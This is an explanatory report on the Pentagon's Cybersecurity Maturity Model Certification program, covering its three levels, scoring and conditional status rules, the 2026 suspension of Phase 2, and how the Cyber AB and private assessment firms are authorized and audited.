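# CMMC: The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Certification Levels and the Assessors Who Grant Them

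## What CMMC is and where it stands

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a program of the US Department of Defense (DoD) for checking that its contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information on their computer systems. It has three levels, which depend on how sensitive the information in a contract is. Each level combines a set of security requirements with a way of checking them: the contractor may assess itself, hire a private assessment firm, or submit to a government team. CMMC has applied to DoD contracts since November 10, 2025. On July 13, 2026 the DoD suspended the next phase, which would have made assessment by a private firm a routine condition of winning many contracts, and as of early December 2026 the suspension still stands. (The DoD has also gone by the name Department of War since September 2025, and most of its documents from 2026 carry that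 name.)

### The contractors and the information they hold

About 200,000 private companies supply the DoD with goods and services, from weapon systems to maintenance, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Officials call these companies the defense industrial base. Roughly three quarters of them are small businesses. Some work only as subcontractors and have no contract with the DoD, but the security duties still apply to them if they receive the information those duties protect.

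CMMC covers two kinds of unclassified information. The first, federal contract information (FCI), is information not meant for public release that the government provides or a contractor generates under a contract. The delivery schedule for an order of truck tires would be FCI if the government has not published it. FCI excludes simple transactional data, such as the details needed to pay an invoice.

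Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is narrower and more sensitive. It covers information that the government, or a company acting on its behalf, creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. A typical example is an export-controlled engineering drawing of a fighter jet's landing gear. A design that a company made for its own purposes and that was never part of government work is not CUI, even if it would be valuable to a competitor.

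Before November 2010, federal agencies used more than 100 different markings for this kind of information, the Department of Defense (2024) wrote when it published the CMMC program rule. An executive order that month replaced them with a single system. US intelligence agencies reported in 2025 that hackers backed by foreign governments were targeting defense companies to obtain this information.

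### Requirements and the checking of requirements

CMMC is almost entirely about verifying that contractors meet security requirements. Most of those requirements are older than the program and would still apply if it were abolished. For example, a contractor must ask for a second proof of identity, besides a password, when an administrator logs in, and verification means checking that it does. Much of the confusion about CMMC comes from conflating the requirements with their verification.

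For FCI, a clause in the general federal procurement rules sets 15 basic requirements. For CUI, a contract clause in the DoD's supplement to those rules (DFARS 252.204-7012) requires contractors to implement NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CMMC uses Revision 2 of the standard, which has 110 requirements. The same clause requires contractors to report cyber incidents and, if they put CUI in the cloud, to use only providers that meet a federal security baseline.

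A companion standard, NIST SP 800-172, adds 35 enhanced requirements to defend against advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced attackers who pursue a target over a long period. CMMC's highest level includes 24 of these requirements. They are the only security requirements the program adds to those contractors already had to meet.

GAO dates the duty to meet the 110 requirements from 2016. Other accounts date it from 2017, because the contract clause gave companies until December 31 of that year to finish implementing the standard. Contractors were subject to the requirements for years before anyone systematically checked whether they complied. A company bidding for a contract represented that it met the standard, and the DoD mostly took its word. A company that fell short had to write a plan for closing the gaps, but NIST SP 800-171 sets no time limit for completing it.

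The DoD's own assessors, the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), examined selected companies. By the department's count, they had assessed 357 entities, including the major prime contractors, by the time of the program rule in October 2024. That is a small number next to a supplier base of 200,000, even allowing for the many suppliers that never handle CUI. In 2019, the DoD's inspector general had found that contractors did not implement the requirements consistently, and the department created CMMC in response.

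### From the first version to the contracting rule

The DoD announced in 2019 that it was developing CMMC, with the stated aim of moving away from "self-attestation". Congress also directed the department, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, to develop a consistent and comprehensive framework for the cybersecurity of the defense industrial base.

The first version of CMMC came out in early 2020. It had five levels, added the DoD's own practices to NIST's, and required an outside assessment of every contractor it covered, including those that held nothing more sensitive than FCI. In September 2020 the DoD issued an interim rule, effective November 30, to write the program into contracts over five years. The rule also required contractors subject to NIST SP 800-171 to report an assessment score, which could come from a self-assessment, to a DoD database called the Supplier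 Performance Risk System before they could win a contract. This reporting requirement outlasted the first version of CMMC.

The interim rule drew about 750 public comments. Companies objected to the framework's complexity, the number of requirements and, above all, the price of outside assessments. GAO notes that many of these objections came from small businesses. The DoD opened an internal review in March 2021 and that November announced a simpler program, often called CMMC 2.0, with three levels instead of five. The new version dropped the DoD's extra practices and allowed self-assessment at Level 1 and for part of Level 2.

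Turning that announcement into law took four more years and two rules. The rules serve different purposes, which matters for understanding what the DoD suspended in 2026.

The program rule, Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 170, was published in October 2024 and took effect on December 16. It establishes the program's levels, the kinds of assessment, the qualifications of assessors, and how long a certificate is valid. Companies could seek certification once the rule took effect, but it gave contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, no way to require it.

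The second rule, the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), lets a solicitation name a CMMC level and a type of assessment. It was published on September 10, 2025, took effect on November 10, and amends Title 48 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which governs federal purchasing. If a bidder lacks a current result at the required level, the contracting officer may not award the contract, exercise an option on it or extend it. The bidder also needs an affirmation on file, a statement by a senior company official that the company still complies. Subcontractors at every tier that handle FCI or CUI need the appropriate status too. The main exception is for purchases of commercial off-the-shelf products.

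In March 2025 the Trump administration listed CMMC among its predecessor's costly regulations and put the program's impact at $42.26 billion, as the law firm Wiley recalled in *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation* (2026). The DoD still finalized the second rule six months later, without significant changes. It first had to deal with the 2020 interim rule, which still contained a compliance date of October 1, 2025, although the Biden administration had put that version on hold. In early September the DoD told contracting officers not to use the old clause, as Friedman (2025) reported in *DOD issues class deviation to postpone CMMC requirement from 2020*. It did this through a class deviation, a standing instruction to depart from the published procurement rules, and used the same instrument again ten months later.

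### The four planned phases

The DoD planned to phase in the requirements by type of assessment, to allow time to train assessors and for companies to work out what they had to do. Four designations can appear in a contract: Level 1 (Self) for FCI; Level 2 (Self) and Level 2 (C3PAO) for CUI; and Level 3 (DIBCAC) for the most critical CUI. A C3PAO, or CMMC third-party assessment organization, is a private firm authorized to carry out Level 2 certification assessments.

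| Phase | Planned start | What the DoD would require in applicable contracts | What it could add at its discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 10, 2025 | Level 1 (Self) and Level 2 (Self) | Level 2 (C3PAO) |
| 2 | November 10, 2026 | Level 2 (C3PAO) | Level 3 (DIBCAC) |
| 3 | November 10, 2027 | Level 3 (DIBCAC) | |
| 4 | November 10, 2028 | All CMMC requirements, including for option periods on earlier contracts | |

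Phase 2 was the most important step for the private assessment industry. Level 2 (Self) would have remained available for contracts involving CUI that was not defense-related, but other CUI contracts would have required more than a company's own score. Phase 1 already let program managers require a C3PAO certificate, so some contracts and solicitations could contain that requirement well before November 2026. The suspension therefore had to deal with existing documents as well as future plans.

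### The suspension of July 13, 2026

The DoD announced the suspension in the release *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), mainly citing the cost and paperwork that CMMC placed on smaller companies. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed one memorandum, and Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, issued another.

The suspension stopped the move to Phase 2 and every later milestone. The detailed instructions are in an attachment, the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*. During the suspension, program managers may designate only Level 1 (Self) or Level 2 (Self). They may not designate Level 2 (C3PAO) or Level 3 (DIBCAC), so they have lost the discretion they had under Phase 1. This leaves the DoD with less power to require certification than it had on July 12.

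The instructions also apply to existing solicitations and contracts. If an open solicitation contains a C3PAO or DIBCAC requirement, the program manager must start an amendment to remove it, and the contracting officer must issue that amendment as soon as practicable. For contracts already signed, contracting officers must remove the requirement before they exercise the next option, or in the next scheduled administrative modification. The department also stopped granting waivers during the review, reasoning that nobody could now impose the certifications a company might want waived.

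Much continues as before:

- Contractors must still assess themselves at Level 1 or Level 2, post the results and file affirmations.
- The contract clause that requires NIST SP 800-171 and the reporting of cyber incidents remains in effect, and so does liability under the False Claims Act for companies that misstate their compliance.
- The DoD keeps the option of "select Government-led assessments".

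That last item is consistent with the ban on Level 3 (DIBCAC) requirements because DIBCAC has two roles. It issues Level 3 certificates, which the DoD currently may not require as a condition of award, and it separately inspects contractors' compliance with NIST SP 800-171, as it did before CMMC existed.

The DoD's instructions for the suspension tell government officials what to put into contracts and what to take out. They do not forbid a company to finish an assessment it is paying for or cancel certificates that C3PAOs have already issued. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told clients that the suspension "pauses any ongoing Phase II assessments", but the instructions contain no such order.

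Davies also set up a CMMC Reform Task Force and gave it 60 days to review the whole program and report to her. Its members come from several DoD offices, including acquisition, intelligence and the general counsel, and from the Small Business Administration and the White House, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Davies declined to name them or say how many there were, but she committed to making their report public. The DoD also sent industry a request for information with seven questions, with answers due by August 14. Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues told contractors in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) that the responses would inform the task force's work. One question was about which security controls reduce risk and which mainly create expense, so the DoD might change the requirements themselves as well as how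 compliance is checked.

### The position in early December 2026

The suspension began as a pair of memoranda and then moved into procurement instructions. In the July revision of its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), the Department of War told contracting officers to remove or revise CMMC requirements in new and existing contracts. Few people noticed, possibly because the same memo dealt with a court order about the Chinese company Alibaba. Press accounts date the step to September. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026), for example, described a class deviation of September 3 as the moment when the policy became an enforceable rule. According to Kiteworks' *CMMC Phase 2 Pause*, the September revision wrote the suspension into the text of the DoD's procurement supplement that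 contracting officers now use.

A class deviation is harder to reverse than a simple suspension, as Washington Technology also suggested, but probably not by much. Under its terms, the July deviation lasts until the DoD rescinds it or incorporates it into the permanent regulations. The department issued three revisions of the document between June 29 and September 3, and another could bring certification back.

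Both underlying rules remain on the books, because a suspension does not rescind them. The National Law Review made this point to contractors over the summer, when it still seemed possible that Phase 2 would start on time in some modified form. To abolish certification permanently or rewrite the levels, the DoD would have to amend the program rule, which normally means publishing a proposal and taking comments. The last such effort took from November 2021 to October 2024.

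The 60-day review was due to end on September 11. On September 9, Davies told a conference that the department had gone through more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, and had held listening sessions with more than 3,000 attendees, MeriTalk reported. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on October 27 that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-standing problems. Since then, the DoD has not announced a decision to resume, replace or end Phase 2. The suspension was still in place on November 10, when certification was to have become routine.

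So a company that bids today for a DoD contract involving CUI must still meet the same 110 requirements and report its own assessment of how well it does so, but the DoD may not ask it for a certificate from anyone else. In June 2026, the council that writes the general federal procurement rules updated a proposal that would extend similar safeguarding and incident-reporting requirements to CUI under all federal contracts, not only the DoD's. Wiley's *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation* notes that if that proposal becomes final as drafted, a smaller CMMC might bring contractors less relief than they expect.

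## The three levels and how a contractor passes them

A CMMC assessment gives a status to a set of computer systems, not to the company that owns them. A large manufacturer may therefore hold several statuses, and systems that never handle DoD information need none. *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the program rule in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), defines four statuses across three levels.

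| Status | Information | Requirements | Who assesses | How often | Affirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (Self) | FCI | 15 | The contractor | Every year | Yearly |
| Level 2 (Self) | CUI outside the defense categories | 110 | The contractor | Every three years | Yearly |
| Level 2 (C3PAO) | CUI in the defense categories | The same 110 | A C3PAO | Every three years | Yearly |
| Level 3 (DIBCAC) | CUI in the most critical programs | The same 110, plus 24 | A C3PAO for the 110, then DIBCAC for the 24 | Every three years, for both | Yearly, for both |

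A company chooses which status to pursue, and the solicitation sets the minimum for the contract. A higher status satisfies the lower ones for the same systems. During the suspension, the DoD may require only the two self-assessed statuses, but companies can still seek Level 2 (C3PAO) voluntarily. The Cyber AB, the private body that authorizes C3PAOs, confirmed this on July 15, according to August Schell's *CMMC Phase II Suspended*.

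### What each level requires

Level 1 requires basic security measures. A company must escort visitors, log who enters its premises, and control keys and badges. It must also keep FCI off its public website and protect its systems against malicious software. Level 1's 15 requirements correspond to 17 of the 110 at Level 2, because NIST split the one on visitors, logs and keys into three.

Level 2 covers 14 areas, including access control, staff training and incident response. For example, contractors must limit failed login attempts, use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), and protect the confidentiality of CUI with encryption that the government has validated under its FIPS standard. Companies often use good commercial encryption that the government hasn't validated, and the scoring rules treat this case separately.

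Many Level 2 requirements leave the details to the contractor. For example, when a requirement calls for something to be done "periodically", the contractor chooses the interval, up to one year.

At Level 3 the DoD itself sets the details that are otherwise left open. A contractor must run a security operations center around the clock, although some of its staff may be remote or on call. It must have an incident response team that it can deploy within 24 hours. At least once a year, it must also carry out or commission penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. Much of this is continuous work that requires skilled people.

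Level 2 assessments use Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, although NIST has since published Revision 3. The DoD plans to adopt Revision 3 through future rulemaking, according to the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Contractors may already implement it, using values that the DoD has set, but they must cover any gaps between the two versions because assessors still judge them against Revision 2.

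### How the DoD chooses a level

The kind of information a contract involves determines whether it needs Level 1 or at least Level 2. For contracts involving CUI, it is harder to decide whether the contractor's own assessment is enough.

The Department of Defense's *CMMC Level Determination* bases the minimum assessment solely on which group of CUI the contractor will handle. The National Archives keeps a registry that sorts all categories of CUI into groups. If the contractor will handle CUI from the Defense group, which includes controlled technical information such as specifications for military equipment, the minimum is a C3PAO certification. For CUI from other groups, such as health records, the minimum is a self-assessment. The contractor's size and security record do not affect the minimum.

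Under the program rule, program managers (the officials who run a purchase) are also supposed to consider how critical the military capability is, the type of program or technology, the threat of losing the information, and the harm a security failure could do. The DoD generally reserves Level 3 for its "most critical programs and technologies".

During Phase 1, the Department of War told program managers to focus on self-assessment, even for CUI from the Defense group. They were to ask for a C3PAO certificate only if market research gave them reason to believe that there were enough qualified bidders, counting the bidders' subcontractors, for adequate competition. So a contract could call for a lower status than its information would normally warrant because too few companies had the higher one.

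Subcontractors do not automatically need the same status as the prime contractor:

- A subcontractor that handles only FCI needs Level 1 (Self), whatever the prime contract requires.
- A subcontractor that handles CUI needs at least Level 2 (Self).
- If the prime contract requires Level 2 (C3PAO) or Level 3 (DIBCAC), a subcontractor that handles CUI needs at least Level 2 (C3PAO).

This gives a prime contractor a reason to send its suppliers as little CUI as it can. The prime also has to ask suppliers for their status, since the DoD does not publish the results. Procurement officials can see the results, and a supplier can print its own record from the Supplier Performance Risk System and send it to the prime.

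Level 3 builds on a C3PAO certification because DIBCAC assesses the 24 additional requirements but makes only limited checks of the 110 from Level 2. For those, it relies on the C3PAO's earlier assessment, which must have found all 110 met on the same systems, with no remediation plan still open. A self-assessment does not count. If DIBCAC finds an unmet Level 2 requirement, it can pause or end the assessment.

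### Drawing the boundary

Before any assessment, the contractor must specify its scope, meaning the systems, people and facilities that the assessment will cover. At Level 1, systems that process, store or transmit FCI are in scope, and the contractor does not have to document the rest. At Level 2, the contractor's equipment falls into five categories, and the assessor treats each one differently.

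| Category | What belongs in it | What the assessor does at Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CUI assets | Anything that processes, stores or transmits CUI | Assesses against all the requirements |
| Security protection assets | Anything that provides security for the systems in scope, such as a firewall | Assesses against the requirements relevant to that function |
| Contractor risk managed assets | Equipment that could handle CUI but that company policy keeps free of it | Reviews the documentation, with a limited check if it raises questions |
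| Specialized assets | Equipment that can handle CUI but that nobody can fully secure, such as a computer-controlled milling machine | Reviews the documentation only |
| Out-of-scope assets | Equipment that cannot handle CUI and does not protect anything that does | Nothing, though the contractor must be ready to justify the exclusion |

For the third and fourth categories, assessors rely largely on the contractor's paperwork. An office computer on the same network as the CUI may go untested because a written policy forbids staff to put CUI on it. Any limited check must not materially add to the length or cost of the assessment. Level 3 is much stricter. DIBCAC treats risk managed assets as CUI assets, and it assesses specialized assets against all 24 Level 3 requirements. If the milling machine cannot meet a requirement alone, its owner may meet it by putting another device between the machine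 and the network.

Since the scope depends on where the CUI is, a company can shrink it by confining its CUI to an enclave, a separate part of its network. For example, a manufacturer with 80 employees could keep its military drawings on a network that only 12 of them use, and bring that network up to the standard. The other 68 could keep using ordinary office systems, as long as those systems cannot reach the CUI and are not used to protect it. A company can also place a smaller Level 3 enclave inside a Level 2 one.

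Virtual desktops are another way to keep equipment out of scope. The CUI stays on a server, and the employee's laptop sends keystrokes and mouse movements and receives a picture of the screen. The laptop is out of scope if the company has configured it to allow nothing more. If the employee could save a file to it, the laptop becomes a CUI asset. The Department of War expects someone to verify the configuration.

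Many contractors outsource part of their computing, and the rule treats cloud providers differently from other outside firms. A cloud service that handles CUI must meet the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, or equivalent requirements. The contractor's own equipment that connects to the service stays in scope. The contractor must document which security tasks belong to each side, so that neither neglects a task such as managing user accounts because it assumes the other is doing it. At Level 3, the 24 additional requirements also apply in the cloud, and the contractor must show that any it leaves to the provider are met.

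If a contractor uses a managed service provider, a firm that runs its computers or networks, the assessor examines the provider's services as part of the contractor's assessment. This can happen even if the provider never receives any CUI, because holding security data about the contractor's systems, such as logs, configuration settings or passwords, is enough. The provider does not need its own CMMC status, and it needs FedRAMP approval only if it is also a cloud provider. A provider with many defense clients may still choose to get certified, to save effort in each client's assessment.

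The two kinds of provider can be hard to tell apart. A managed service provider that only administers a cloud subscription held by the contractor is not a cloud provider, even if it resold the subscription. If the managed service provider itself contracts with the cloud company and modifies the service, it may count as a cloud provider and have to meet the FedRAMP requirements.

### How an assessor judges a requirement

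The 110 requirements are short, often a single sentence, and leave room for argument about what satisfies them. A companion document, NIST SP 800-171A, breaks them down into 320 assessment objectives, statements that an assessor finds to be true or not. The requirement to limit unsuccessful logon attempts has two objectives, that the company has defined how it limits them and that it uses that method. If a company's software locks accounts after several wrong passwords but the company never decided on a limit, it would probably fail the first objective and therefore the whole requirement.

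NIST SP 800-171A gives assessors three methods: examine, interview and test. For the logon requirement, an assessor might read the company's policy, ask an administrator how it works, and then type a wrong password until the account locks. Assessors do not have to use all three on every objective.

Contractors who assess themselves must use the same objectives. McDermott's *CMMC Level 2*, a law firm's guide, notes that Level 1 uses this procedure too. On paper, then, Level 2 (Self) and Level 2 (C3PAO) differ only in who conducts the examination.

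Each requirement is marked met, not met or not applicable. It is met only if the evidence satisfies every applicable objective, so failing one objective means "not met". The evidence must be final. An assessor cannot accept a draft policy, even if the company already follows it. "Not applicable" counts as met, so a company with no publicly accessible systems in scope does not lose points on the requirement to separate such systems from its internal network.

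A requirement can also count as met when the company has a known shortcoming, in three situations:

- Full compliance is not feasible for a particular piece of equipment, such as a test instrument or a system that must replicate one already in military use. The company must describe this "enduring exception" in its security plan.
- Something has gone wrong after the company implemented the requirement, and a fix is available or on its way. The company must track this "temporary deficiency" in an operational plan of action and show progress, but there is no standard deadline.
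- The DoD's chief information officer has already ruled that the requirement does not apply, or that an alternative measure is equally effective.

An example of the second situation is a company that uses validated encryption for which the vendor issues a security patch. The government may not have validated the patched version, but the company can install it and still count the requirement as met. A company that never had validated encryption cannot meet the requirement this way.

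### The Level 2 score

Scoring starts at 110 and subtracts points for each unmet requirement. The values, in eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, depend on the damage that a gap could do:

- Five points, if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of CUI. Failing to scan for vulnerabilities is an example.
- Three points, if the effect is specific and confined, such as failing to screen people before giving them access to CUI.
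- One point, if the effect is limited or indirect, such as not limiting logon attempts.

The score is therefore 110 − 5a − 3b − c, where a, b and c are the numbers of unmet requirements worth five, three and one points. The rule assigns five points to 42 requirements, three to 14 and one to 51. Two more have an adjustable value because partial implementation still helps. A company loses three points if it uses multi-factor authentication only for remote and privileged users, such as administrators, and five if it does not use it at all. It also loses three points if its encryption lacks federal validation, and five if it has no encryption.

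The last of the 110 requirements, the system security plan, has no point value. The plan describes the systems in scope and explains how the company meets each requirement. Without an up-to-date plan, the assessment cannot be completed and the company gets no score. A company that had a plan but met no other requirement would score minus 203.

The scale, which is older than CMMC's current form, follows the DoD's 2020 method for scoring self-assessments, as McDermott points out. CMMC adds a pass mark.

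### Remediation plans and conditional status

A contractor that meets all 110 requirements gets a final status. One that falls slightly short can get a conditional status, which also makes it eligible to win a contract, if it lists its gaps in a remediation plan. It must then fix them within 180 days. To get a conditional status at Level 2, a contractor must meet all three conditions in section 170.21 of the rule.

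1. The score must be at least 80 percent of 110, which is 88 points.
2. No requirement in the plan may be worth more than one point. The only exception is encryption that the company uses but that lacks federal validation, at three points.
3. The plan may not include any of six barred requirements. These are the system security plan, escorting visitors, logging physical access, managing physical access, controlling external connections, and controlling what the company posts publicly.

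Apart from the security plan, every item on the third list is a Level 1 requirement that is worth only one point at Level 2. The other Level 1 requirements are worth three or five points at Level 2, so the second condition already excludes them. Together, the two conditions prevent a company from deferring anything it would have to do for FCI alone. In total, 63 of the 110 requirements can never be deferred.

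Four invented companies show how the conditions work together.

| Company | Unmet requirements | Score | Share of 110 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three permitted one-point requirements, and encryption without federal validation | 104 | 94.5% | Conditional status |
| B | One five-point requirement | 105 | 95.5% | No status |
| C | The log of physical access | 109 | 99.1% | No status |
| D | 22 permitted one-point requirements | 88 | 80% | Conditional status |

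Company A loses three points for its small gaps and three for its encryption, which leaves it with 104 out of 110. That is well above 88, the rule permits small gaps of this kind, and the encryption falls under the exception. Company B has a higher score and only one gap, but the gap is worth five points, so it cannot go into a plan. Company B must fix it before it can hold any Level 2 status. It would also have to fix the gap first if it had given multi-factor authentication only to its administrators and remote users. It would then lose three points, the same as Company A loses for encryption, but there is no exception for multi-factor authentication.

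Company C fails because of a single logbook, while Company D passes with 22 unmet requirements. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether a contractor qualifies, because the result depends on which requirements the contractor failed.

Conditional status is temporary. If Company A gets its status on March 1, 2027, it has until August 28 to fix all four gaps and pass a closeout assessment, which covers only those gaps. As in the first assessment, the company must assess itself for Level 2 (Self), while a C3PAO must assess it for a certification. According to the Department of War, a C3PAO can finalize the closeout only once. If it finds even one gap still open, the conditional status ends and the company must start again with a new assessment. The status also expires automatically if nobody finalizes a closeout by the deadline.

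A company that loses the status in the middle of a contract is exposed to the usual remedies for breach, and it cannot win further contracts that require the same status until it earns a new one. If Company A succeeds, its final status lasts until March 1, 2030, because the three years run from the date of the conditional status and include the time spent on repairs.

Level 1 has no score and no remediation plan. The contractor meets all 15 requirements or it has no status.

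Level 3 has a simpler scale. Each of the 24 requirements is worth one point, and none is worth five, because the most serious gaps should have come to light at Level 2. To meet the 80 percent threshold, a contractor needs at least 20 points, so it can have at most four gaps. Those gaps cannot include any of seven requirements, among them the security operations center, the incident response team, the two requirements on supply chain risk and the one on specialized assets. The 180-day limit is the same, and DIBCAC carries out the closeout.

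### Affirmations

Because a company's network can change in the three years between assessments, a senior official responsible for its compliance must submit an affirmation when the company gains a conditional or final status, after any closeout, and every year after that. The official attests that the company meets the requirements and will keep meeting them. Level 3 requires two yearly affirmations, one for the 110 requirements assessed by the C3PAO and one for the 24 assessed by DIBCAC.

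The DoD can send DIBCAC to inspect a contractor at any time, and DIBCAC's findings override the status on record. But for most companies, the only regular check between assessments is the annual affirmation, which a company official signs even at the levels where an outsider did the assessment. The contractor must keep the evidence from each assessment for six years, so an investigator could later compare it with what the official signed. If the official fails to affirm in any year, the status lapses, even if the company's security has not changed.

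## The private assessors and how they are authorized

The DoD has a contract with one nonprofit, the Cyber AB, which authorizes the private firms that certify DoD contractors. These firms sell assessments to the contractors, and the DoD neither picks nor pays the firms. A certificate therefore depends on a series of earlier approvals, only some of which the DoD makes itself.

| Who | What they decide | Who can overrule or remove them |
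|---|---|---|
| DoD program office | The requirements for assessments, accreditation and training | The DoD's chief information officer, whose staff it belongs to |
| Cyber AB | Which firms may work as C3PAOs, and how appeals end | The DoD, which can review its decisions and disqualify it over foreign ties |
| ISACA, a professional association | Who may work as a certified assessor | The Cyber AB, which authorized it for this role |
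| C3PAO | Whether a contractor gets a certificate | The Cyber AB, for misconduct or breach of its agreement, and the DoD, over foreign ties |
| Certified assessor | Whether the contractor meets each requirement | ISACA, which must renew the certification every three years, and the Cyber AB, which investigates misconduct |
| Contractor | Which systems to put forward, and which C3PAO to hire | The DoD, if DIBCAC finds that the contractor falls short |

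The program office monitors the Cyber AB's work and investigates claims that conflicts of interest have influenced its decisions. Under the eCFR's *Government Roles and Responsibilities*, the office must also investigate signs that a contractor does not deserve its CMMC status. Tips can come from the Cyber AB, a C3PAO or anyone else who knows the contractor's security practices, which would include its employees. The office can then review the assessment records or have DIBCAC conduct its own assessment, whose findings override those of the C3PAO.

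### The Cyber AB

The Cyber AB began in January 2020 as a Maryland nonprofit called the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Accreditation Body. It signed a memorandum of understanding with the DoD that March and a contract in November. It took its present name in June 2022. The contract can last at most ten and a half years, until about May 2031.

Section 170.8 of the program rule (eCFR, *Accreditation Body*) allows only one accreditation body at a time. A C3PAO that dislikes the Cyber AB's terms therefore cannot switch to another body, and the DoD would have no ready replacement if it lost confidence in the Cyber AB.

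Under the "no-cost" contract, the DoD pays nothing for the work, so much of the money has to come from the companies and people who take part in the program. A firm that wants to become a C3PAO pays an application fee and later an activation fee, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025). Each C3PAO's agreement also requires it to pay for the right to offer assessments. The Cyber AB must show the program office all its plans for raising revenue, but section 170.8 does not cap any fee. Because the Cyber AB earns money from the firms it admits, the conflict-of-interest rules for its staff and directors are important.

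The Cyber AB writes the requirements for authorizing C3PAOs, subject to the program office's approval. It also keeps the public list of authorized firms and enforces a code of professional conduct. It must tell the DoD within 72 hours of opening an investigation under the code and report the outcome within 15 business days of finishing. It has to pass many of the same checks as the firms it supervises, including a review of foreign ties, background investigations of its directors and staff, and a DIBCAC assessment of its network every three years.

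The Cyber AB has recently given up some of its other work. ISACA now certifies the individual assessors. An organization called the Cyber EF runs the Marketplace, the online directory where contractors look for a C3PAO, and administers the registered practitioners, who help contractors prepare. The Cyber AB described this division of labor in its August 2026 *Response to the DoW's "Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden (RFI)"*.

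The rule also requires the Cyber AB to comply with ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for the competence, consistency and impartiality of organizations that accredit others, and to pass a peer assessment by other accreditation bodies. The deadline has slipped by more than four years. Inside Cybersecurity reported that the original contract set it at October 31, 2022, and it was later moved to April 30, 2023. The Cyber AB missed that date too, and in September 2023 someone complained to the DoD's hotline. Two months later, the DoD amended the contract to allow 24 months from the start of the revised program, so the deadline is now December 2026 at the earliest. The inspector general then concluded that the Cyber AB was complying with its contract, as amended.

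The Cyber AB's *Frequently asked questions* gave the end of fiscal year 2026 as the target for recognition. As of May 2026, its *CMMC Accreditation* page still described the organization as pursuing recognition. The rule's text is now out of date. It requires the Cyber AB to join the arrangements of two international bodies, ILAC and IAF, but according to Singapore's accreditation body, SAC, a single new organization took over their work on January 1, 2026.

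### How a firm becomes a C3PAO

The inspector general counted 12 requirements for authorization. The Cyber AB is responsible for ten of them and the DoD for the other two, which are a background check by the program office and the assessment by DIBCAC. Together with the conditions in section 170.9 of the rule, set out in eCFR's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*, they form roughly this sequence:

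1. The firm applies to the Cyber AB and pays the application fee. The Cyber AB examines its finances and legal record, with the help of a risk score from the commercial data company Dun & Bradstreet. If the score is worse than "moderate", the Cyber AB's leadership takes a closer look.
2. The program office checks the people behind the firm. It uses an outside company whose AI software searches watchlists, news reports and other sources for links to foreign adversaries, financial crime or cybersecurity fraud.
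3. The firm goes through a review of foreign ownership, control or influence. It discloses its foreign interests on a standard form, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does security vetting for the DoD, assesses the risk. The program office then decides whether the firm is eligible.
4. DIBCAC assesses the firm's own network against the 110 requirements of Level 2.
5. The firm signs the C3PAO agreement and the code of conduct, pays the activation fee, and shows that it has insurance, an appeals process and qualified assessors.
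6. The Cyber AB authorizes the firm and lists it on the Marketplace.

As part of the foreign-ownership review, the Cyber AB interviews the firm's senior managers and confirms that its owners are US citizens. Public companies, global partnerships and companies owned through an employee stock plan get an enhanced analysis, presumably because their owners are harder to identify. After authorization, a C3PAO must report any change in its foreign interests within 15 business days, and it loses its authorization if the program office finds the change disqualifying.

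DIBCAC holds aspiring C3PAOs to a stricter standard than contractors face in a Level 2 assessment. A contractor can get a conditional status with as many as 22 small gaps, but an aspiring C3PAO fails if it misses a single requirement. In December 2022, DIBCAC found that one applicant had not adequately implemented 23 of the 110 requirements. For example, the firm was supposed to fix vulnerabilities in line with its risk assessments, but it had never done one. It appealed without supporting documents, and DIBCAC upheld the result.

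A firm that passes does not receive a CMMC status, so it cannot use the result to bid for defense contracts. The Cyber AB considers this unfair to the C3PAOs, about 80 percent of which are small businesses. It also cites these small firms as proof that small companies can meet the standard. They are some evidence of that, but C3PAOs work in cybersecurity, and a machine shop of the same size would probably find the requirements much harder to meet. The Cyber AB acknowledges that some applicants have failed.

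### What the inspector general found

The inspector general's auditors examined the files of 11 of the 48 firms that the Cyber AB had authorized by September 2023. They concluded that the DoD had not ensured that the authorization process was effective. The Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code of conduct on file for two of the firms, and its chief executive suggested that the documents had gone missing during a change of computer systems. The Cyber AB also had not verified that the person in charge of quality control at four of the firms held the required certification. The program office had told the Cyber AB about that requirement but had never put it in writing.

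The auditors found that the Cyber AB had not adequately verified the staff at any of the 11 firms. To confirm that an assessor or quality lead worked for a firm, it asked for the person's business email address and checked that the format matched the firm's other addresses. The auditors pointed out that an address can stay active after its owner has left.

The auditors also watched DIBCAC assess three applicants. They agreed with nearly all of its conclusions but thought it had wrongly passed two firms on the requirement to disable inactive accounts. One firm, which had only two employees, had never defined how long an account could go unused before being disabled. DIBCAC's parent agency conceded that this firm should have failed the requirement but disputed the other case.

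The sample was small, and the auditors did not design it to represent all C3PAOs. The sampled firms had also received authorization before the current program rule took effect. The DoD said that every C3PAO would need reauthorization before starting work under the new program. The rule now also requires quality reviewers to be certified assessors.

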